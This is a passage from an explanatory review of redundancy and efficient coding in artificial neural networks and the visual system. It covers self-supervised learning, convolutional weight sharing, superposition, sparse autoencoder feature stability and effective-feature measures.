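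Das and Chaudhari replaced the check with separate targets for the length and direction of each code. Their largest network reached 78.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after 400 passes. VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA, reached 77.0 per cent with the same kind of network and number of passes. But iBOT, an older method that avoids collapse by other means, reached 79.8 per cent with a smaller network. As of late 2026, methods that set a statistical target for the code are competitive on this test but not the most accurate.

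### Symmetry built into the network

Barlow Twins learns from examples which changes to ignore. A designer can instead build a symmetry into the network. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small filter at every position in an image, on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one place is also worth detecting elsewhere.

The saving in weights is enormous even for a small image. Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, used a network whose input has 32 by 32 pixels and three colours. Its first layer applies six filters, each covering 5 by 5 pixels, at 28 by 28 positions, which gives 4,704 outputs. Leaving out the constant added to each output, the number of weights would be:

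| First layer | Weights |
|---|---|
| Every output connects to the whole image | 14,450,688 |
| Every output has its own 5 by 5 filter | 352,800 |
| Six filters shared across all positions | 450 |

Sharing filters removes redundancy from the description of the network, but its activity can still be redundant because neighbouring outputs can be highly correlated. Sharing also preserves information about position, since moving an object in the image moves the response to it. The next layer makes position less precise by replacing each 2 by 2 block of outputs with a single number.

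Building a symmetry into a network hurts its performance if the task lacks that symmetry. For example, if a digit reader's code stays the same when the page is turned upside down, 6 and 9 get the same code, and no later layer can separate them. If all ten digits are equally common and the others remain distinct, the code carries 3.12 bits about the digit instead of 3.32, and even the best classifier gets one digit in ten wrong. Using the same filters at every orientation but keeping their outputs separate avoids this problem. Sharing the filters still reduces the number of weights, and later layers can use the digit's orientation.

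For an animal, even symmetry across positions is only approximate, since the sky is usually above and the ground below. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) describes shared filters as a crude approximation to the layout and local connections of the early visual cortex.

Networks can also learn by matching each other's codes without sharing weights. In *Semantic representations emerge in biologically inspired ensembles of cross-supervising neural networks*, Urbach and Schneidman (2025) trained ten separate networks to give similar codes to the same image and different codes to different images. Each network received a fixed part of every image. After training, a linear classifier could identify objects from a single network's code better than before. The individual networks did best when each received about 15 per cent of the image. With much more, they could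 probably match their codes by relying on simple details that they all received.

### Narrow layers and retina-like filters

A network can develop the receptive fields that efficient coding predicts even if its training objective does not include reducing redundancy. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) trained convolutional networks to name the object in small greyscale images. The first two layers modelled the retina, and later layers modelled the visual cortex. Most layers had 32 channels, each applying one filter across the whole image, but the researchers varied the number at the retina's output.

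When that layer had 32 channels, it mostly developed oriented filters. With one, two or four channels, it developed filters with a centre and an opposing surround, and oriented filters appeared in the next layer, where the network widened again. When Lindsey and colleagues added a second narrow layer to represent the thalamus, both narrow layers developed centre-surround filters. This matches the order in real visual systems, where oriented cells become common only in the cortex, after the pathway widens.

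Using fewer channels reduces both the number of units and the number of cell types, so either could have caused the change. To separate the two effects, Lindsey and colleagues let every unit in the retina have its own filter. This network had too many weights to train from scratch, so they first trained the ordinary version and then replaced its first two layers. Centres and surrounds still appeared, and the units still divided into ON and OFF groups. The number of units therefore seems to matter more than the number of types.

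These networks do not show that the retina has to compress the image, because their narrow layer has at least as many outputs as the image has pixels. A single channel has one output per pixel, and four channels have four. The layer is narrow only compared with the layers around it, whereas the optic nerve is narrow compared with its input. Noise and a penalty on activity had produced centres and surrounds in Karklin and Simoncelli's model, but when Lindsey and colleagues tried them without a narrow layer, the filters remained oriented. Different constraints can evidently produce retina-like filters, so finding such filters in an animal does not reveal which constraint produced them.

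The model retina also responded less linearly when fewer cortical layers followed it. Its responses then made the picture harder to reconstruct but separated the categories of object better. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that animals with little visual cortex use the retina to detect important features, as frogs do, while primates use it mainly to pass on information. This could partly reconcile efficient coding with Meister's view that the retina selects what the animal needs.

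Slapik found a similar pattern in networks with two to five layers and no narrow layer. The first layer of the shallowest networks responded more selectively than in deeper ones, and a linear classifier could identify objects from it more accurately. Artificial networks are useful here because every network in the experiment learned the same task from the same pictures, while real species also differ in their surroundings, predators and other senses. But both sets of experiments used only one task, naming objects in ten categories, and an animal's retina serves many tasks.

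### The case for moderate redundancy

Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, argue that networks generalise best with a moderate amount of redundancy. Too much wastes capacity, but with too little, a network has no other source for information that noise has corrupted. They measured redundancy from the code's principal components. If component $i$ holds a fraction $v_i$ of the variance and the code has $D$ units, then

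$$R_{\text{spec}} = 1 - \frac{1}{D}\exp\left(-\sum_i v_i \ln v_i\right)$$

If the variance of a four-unit code is split equally between two components, the code has a redundancy of 0.5. By this measure, independent units are also redundant if their variances are unequal.

Bi and colleagues tested the idea with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in the missing parts of images, in this case 75 per cent of each one. They added a penalty on redundancy and then tested how well a linear classifier could use the code:

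| Weight of penalty | Redundancy | Reconstruction error | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.0293 | 35.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.0293 | 36.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.0297 | 41.4% |
| 500 | 0.19 | 0.0315 | 39.6% |

Reducing redundancy from 0.96 to 0.51 fairly clearly helped, but the evidence that reducing it further does harm is a 1.8-point drop in accuracy between two training runs. The penalty in the last run was also 50,000 times as heavy as in the one before, and reconstruction got worse. The network may have lost accuracy because the penalty interfered with its main task, rather than because the code needed more redundancy.

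The mathematical argument is also inconclusive. Bi and colleagues prove that the best level of redundancy lies between the extremes, but they assume that reconstruction error first falls and then rises as redundancy increases, which is most of what they need to show. They acknowledge that methods that learn by telling images apart may still do best with minimal redundancy.

Other experiments have found that accuracy falls when a redundancy penalty is pushed too far, but they are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Zollikofer and colleagues' linear method, accuracy fell sharply once the penalty's weight passed 0.25, which they attribute to the penalty outweighing the agreement term. Mansur and Zylberberg trained some networks one layer at a time and others all at once. In their widest four-layer networks, training all layers at once gave a lower Barlow Twins loss but also lower final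 accuracy. In one such run, accuracy peaked at 77.4 per cent after 260 passes and had fallen to 75.4 per cent by the end. The lowest loss therefore does not always give the highest accuracy, but because the loss includes both agreement and redundancy, the result does not show which was pushed too far.

Das and Chaudhari provide better evidence that some dependence is useful, because they identify what it represents. In an isotropic Gaussian code, a code's length is independent of its direction. But minimising the agreement term favours short codes for ambiguous images, whose altered copies have codes that point in more varied directions. If all copies of image $i$ have codes of length $\rho_i$ and their directions disagree by an amount $D_i$, the agreement term is proportional to $\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i$. Suppose two images have disagreements of 1 and 4, and the available lengths are 1 and 2.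 The sum is $1 + 16 = 17$ if the ambiguous image gets the longer code, and $4 + 4 = 8$ if the clear image does.

When Das and Chaudhari added a term that made a code's length and direction more independent, accuracy on ImageNet-100 averaged 79.98 per cent over three runs. Without the term, length and direction were much more strongly dependent, and accuracy was 81.00 per cent. The difference is small, and the term may have interfered with training in other ways. But the dependence clearly carries useful information. On the full ImageNet collection, a classifier correctly identified 76.7 per cent of all test images and 91.8 per cent of the tenth with the longest codes, so a later stage could use a code's length to judge how much to trust it.

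## Redundancy inside networks trained for other goals

The Barlow Twins objective includes a term that penalizes redundancy, but the objectives of most artificial networks don't. An image classifier learns to name objects, and a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If these networks still learn efficient codes, such codes probably help with many tasks, including those unrelated to saving capacity.

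Trained networks seem to pack many features into few units, as a compact code would, but they often have more units, and even whole layers, than they need.

### Five features in two units

Superposition is the storage of more features than there are units, in overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a very small network. Its input is a list $x$ of $M$ features, each of which is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network passes them through $N$ units, fewer than $M$, and then tries to rebuild the list:

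$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ contains an adjustable constant for each output. Training reduces the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Each column of $W$ gives the direction in which one feature changes the units' activations.

The network stores only the $N$ most important features if it has no ReLU or if the features are usually active. With the ReLU, it stores more features than it has units as the features become sparser. For example, with two units and five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time, it arranges the features' directions as a regular pentagon.

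Suppose each feature is either on or off. When only one is on, the signal $W^{T}h$ is proportional to 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours in the pentagon and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, a negative $b$ removes the 0.31s, and slightly larger weights bring the active feature's value back up to 1. Two units are therefore enough to recover any one of the five features exactly.

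Errors arise when two features are on together. If they are neighbours, both outputs are too high, at 1.45. If they are not, their directions largely cancel, so both outputs are zero and the output for the feature between them is 0.45, although that feature is off. The alternative is to give two features a unit each and replace the other three with their averages. The better choice depends on how often features coincide:

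| Chance that each feature is on | Average squared error, two features stored | Average squared error, pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.51 |

In the first row, two or more features occur together in only 2.3 per cent of inputs, so the overlap rarely adds to the network's error. In the last row, they occur together in 81 per cent.

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved how large the gain from overlap can be in a similar network that raises its outputs to an odd power instead of using a ReLU. When outputs are cubed and features are very sparse, doubling the number of units roughly doubles the error reduction possible with a non-overlapping code, but increases the reduction possible with the best overlapping code about eightfold. Overlap brings no such gain when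 the output is linear.

The pentagon uses fewer units than features, but its two units are not independent. Its directions balance, so the units are uncorrelated. However, if one feature lines up with the first unit and each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, the units share 0.91 of the 1.43 bits of information they carry together. This is hidden redundancy in Barlow's sense, which a test for correlation would not detect.

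The toy network is trained to reconstruct its input through a narrow layer, which is already an efficient coding objective. It shows what a good compact code looks like, but it doesn't show that a classifier would learn one. Its input features are also independent, unlike most features of real data.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of text. With 200 units, the network gave words on related subjects similar directions. This clustering was weaker with 800 units but returned when training penalised large weights. In a network with 1,000 units, the twelve months formed a circle. "December" partly activates "Christmas", and this interference usually helps because the two words often appear together.

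Two features can have similar directions without their units having similar signals, so these clusters are not necessarily redundancy that the network failed to remove. Principal components exploit correlations in the same way, yet their outputs are uncorrelated.

Correlations in the inputs also determine which features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the arrangements of features that networks reach in separate training runs. The arrangements' correlation between runs was only 0.17 or 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, but 0.80 to 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated. If features are independent, which ones share a unit is largely arbitrary.

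### How sparse autoencoders look for features

Nobody knows in advance what features a real network uses. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them from the first network's activity. It turns the activity $h$ of a layer into a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds $h$ from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

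$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_i |z_i|$$

The loss $L$ is the one Olshausen and Field used for sparse coding, with a layer's activity in place of an image patch. The main difference is speed. Ramos and colleagues note that sparse coding has to solve an optimisation problem for every input, while an autoencoder computes $z$ in a single pass. Many recent versions replace the activity penalty, $\alpha\sum|z_i|$, with TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

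Compressed sensing explains why a few units can hold so many recoverable features. If features have random directions and at most $k$ of $n$ are active at once, the number of units needed grows as $k\ln(n/k)$ (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*). Ignoring a constant factor, 10 active features out of 1,000 need 46 units, and 10 out of a million need only 115.

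### Features that change between training runs

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), two autoencoders trained on the same network activity often share fewer than half their features, even when they differ only in their random starting point. They should find the same features if the network has a definite set.

The features that seem to matter most can fail to reappear in another run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removed features one at a time and measured how much worse a language model became at predicting text. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal hurt prediction most had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

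They traced this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few units at a few tokens. These values depend little on the text and serve mainly to direct the model's attention. Because of them, a single direction accounts for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models tested. The variance is far more concentrated than in mouse V1, where it follows a power law. Since much of the variance in these layers depends little on the input, it is a poor measure of information here.

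An autoencoder can reconstruct this direction with one feature that points along it, or with several features at an angle to it whose perpendicular components cancel. Two features angled 45 degrees to either side would each need an activity of 0.71 to replace a single activity of 1. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it permits either solution, and different training runs can reach different ones. A penalty on total activity favours the single feature, whose total activity is 1 instead of 1.41.

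When Delisle and Tan restored the kind of penalty that Olshausen and Field used and TopK leaves out, the proportion of GPT-2's top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, and reconstruction hardly changed. Slanted features still made up 73 per cent of the top 50, so the penalty led different runs to learn similar slanted features rather than eliminating them. Removing the dominant direction before training also raised the proportion that recurred, to between 73 and 99.5 per cent in the affected models.

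The dominant direction also makes reconstruction look better than it is. If that direction holds 97 per cent of the variance, as in GPT-2, an autoencoder that reconstructs it perfectly but misses 14 per cent of the remaining variance has an overall error of only 0.4 per cent. In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction.

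Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about importance. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them made little difference. Both results can be true, because Delisle and Tan's troublesome features make up only about 1 per cent of the dictionary. Their effect would hardly show in the random samples of features that Gerasimov and colleagues removed.

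Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs span much the same subspace. Similarly, two people could reach every point on a sheet of paper by combining different pairs of arrows, as long as the arrows in each pair are not parallel. An autoencoder may therefore find the right subspace even if there is no single correct set of features within it.

Too little data is another cause of instability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared small training runs with a 500-million-token run. For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of features closely matched those from the full run after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the full run's after 5 million tokens, so it is a bad test of whether the features are right.

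The most encouraging results come from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each representation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very large fixed set. They prove that, with a suitable level of sparsity, a small autoencoder should recover roughly the most common atomic features, and a larger one should keep these and add rarer ones. Many researchers had instead expected broad features to split into narrower ones as the autoencoder grew.

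Peng and colleagues tested dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features, whereas the collections usually had no principal components in common. Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones. The theory had predicted this, but a simple account of feature splitting would not.

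Some researchers doubt that networks need untangling. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing units of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after architectural improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged. This would be surprising if the units had been confusing because there were too few of them. The result is evidence against superposition, but not evidence of an efficient code, because units that are easy to interpret can still repeat each other.

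### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to measure how tightly a layer packs its features. They add up each feature's activity over many inputs and divide by the total to get its share, $p_i$. The number of effective features, $F$, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and superposition, $\psi$, is that number divided by the number of units, $N$:

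$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If four features have equal shares of the activity, $F$ is 4, so a layer of two units has a superposition of 2. If one feature has 70 per cent of the activity and the others have 10 per cent each, $F$ falls to 2.56 and superposition to 1.28, because rarely used features count for less. A superposition above 1 means that the layer holds more effective features than it has units.

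Bereska and colleagues checked the measure on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 units. Estimates from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with estimates from the networks' weights, where the overlap between features is directly visible.

In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the number of effective features rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, rose again and then fell before the output. It peaked in an early feed-forward layer, at 5,600 according to the paper's text but at 10,000, or 20 times the number of units, according to a caption. Either figure would mean heavy superposition. In a network learning modular arithmetic, the number dropped sharply when the network stopped relying on memorised answers and began to solve new problems. This is some evidence that learning a general rule can shorten a code even when code length is not part of the objective.

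Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on inputs with small changes chosen to make it fail, had mixed effects on superposition, the overlap between features. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes such attacks easier because a change to one feature disturbs others, so adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska and colleagues found that it did when the task was hard for the network's size. The number of effective features fell by up to 60 per cent in classifiers with ten categories, but rose in those with two, sometimes doubling. In wide versions of the image classifier ResNet-18, early layers lost features while late layers gained them.

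The measure assumes that features are directions, that they contribute independently, and that the autoencoder has found them. The second assumption is a serious limitation here because four features that always fire together at equal strength also give an $F$ of 4, although any one of them can be used to predict the other three. $F$ measures how evenly a network spreads its activity over its features, but it can't detect redundancy between them. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that features which always occur together may inflate the count, and they recommend using it to compare networks rather than as a literal number of features.

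### Copies, removable layers and rotated features

Other findings suggest that networks have spare capacity. Bereska and colleagues studied a program for reversing sequences that had been compiled into a network with 45 dimensions. The network's activity contained only 12 effective features, and compressing it towards 12 dimensions did little harm. Compressing it further damaged performance instead of producing superposition, and networks that learned the task from examples behaved the same way. This is probably because reversing a sequence uses most of the features on every input, so they are not sparse enough to overlap.

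Diego Doimo and colleagues reported in 2022 that when an image classifier's last hidden layer is wide enough, its units form groups that carry the same information and differ only in independent noise. This happened only in networks that fitted their training data perfectly and used regularisation, which discourages overfitting. Sixteen exact copies of a unit would be 94 per cent redundant by Shannon's measure, but repetition can be worthwhile when each copy has its own noise, as it can in the optic nerve.

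Whole layers can be dispensable too. In 2024, Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to half the layers of some language models, retrained them briefly, and found little loss on question-answering tests. The removed layers may have done things those tests don't measure, so the result puts an upper limit on how much of the network is needed for the tests but doesn't show how much is surplus.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe the individual units of language models as sparse and predictable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports their finding that removing the weakest 92 per cent of activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. This means that the model relies mostly on a few units at any one time, as in a sparse code. It doesn't mean that 92 per cent of the units are unnecessary,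 because different units can be weak for different inputs.

Image classifiers also learn the same feature at many orientations. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described such families in InceptionV1, including units that each detect a curve facing a different way. The network applies each filter at every position but not at every angle, so it has to learn each rotated version separately. One curve filter and a list of angles would describe the whole family almost as well. This symmetry makes the weights redundant, just as the matching sides of Attneave's ink bottle make its picture redundant.

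The units' activity need not be redundant, though. A curve at one orientation mainly excites the detectors tuned to nearby angles, so later layers can get the curve's orientation from which detectors respond. V1 likewise has cells tuned to many orientations at each place in the visual field. Merging these cells would shorten the description of the cortex but lose the orientation of every edge.

### What is scarce in a brain and in a network

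Superposition reduces the number of units a network needs, but the cortex has plenty of neurons and more reason to limit impulses. In most artificial networks, the number of units is fixed and an active unit uses no more resources than a silent one. These differences should favor overlapping codes in artificial networks and sparse ones in the cortex, but language models also have sparse activity, even though their training doesn't penalize activity.

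Overlap should also make it harder to count how often each feature occurs, which was Barlow's objection to compact codes. Artificial networks largely avoid this problem because training adjusts all the weights together to reduce an error, and the next layer can combine many units to pick out one direction. A neuron that learns only from its own inputs may not be able to avoid it.

Hidden dependence also makes brains and networks hard to compare. Liu and colleagues considered two systems that encode the same independent features in unrelated random directions. By their formula, if each system compresses 1,000 features into 100 units, a standard measure of similarity gives about 0.09, where 1 means identical. With 500 units each, it gives 0.33. Two systems that share only some of their features can score higher than two that share all of them, if they compress less. In simulations, recovering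 the features before comparing the systems brought the score back to nearly 1, as long as the features were sparse enough. A low score between a brain area and a network may therefore reflect differences in how they arrange their features rather than in which features they have.

### Predictions and explanations after the fact

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue that brains and networks often develop similar representations because both are under pressure to compress. A code that relies on an accidental correlation needs extra bits for the exceptions whenever the surroundings change, so codes based on stable regularities should need fewer bits in the long run. Dittrich and Kinne attribute the differences between brains and networks to resources, arguing that brains signal sparsely because energy is scarce, while networks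 can have surplus parameters because computation is plentiful.

That explanation is plausible, but it came after both the similarities and the differences were known. An account that explains compact codes by scarce resources and surplus units by abundant ones can fit almost any network unless someone measures the resources first. Similarly, one would have to measure the noise in a layer before deciding whether its copied units are wasteful.

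The toy model predicts that overlap appears when features are sparse and disappears when they are dense. The sequence-reversing networks fit this, but Bereska and colleagues had expected superposition in them and offered the explanation afterwards. The prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition failed. They propose instead that the effect depends on how hard the task is for the network's size, which still needs testing on much larger models. Peng and colleagues' predictions did better, but they concern which features a network has, not how efficiently it stores them, and a network made of atomic features could still waste half its units.

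Dittrich and Kinne propose an experiment that could count against their account. Researchers would train networks of the same design on the same images, varying only the kinds of change the networks must handle. If compression under changing conditions shapes the code, networks trained on changes like those an animal encounters should resemble the brain more closely, even after controlling for task accuracy. If accuracy alone explained the resemblance, compression would add nothing to the explanation.
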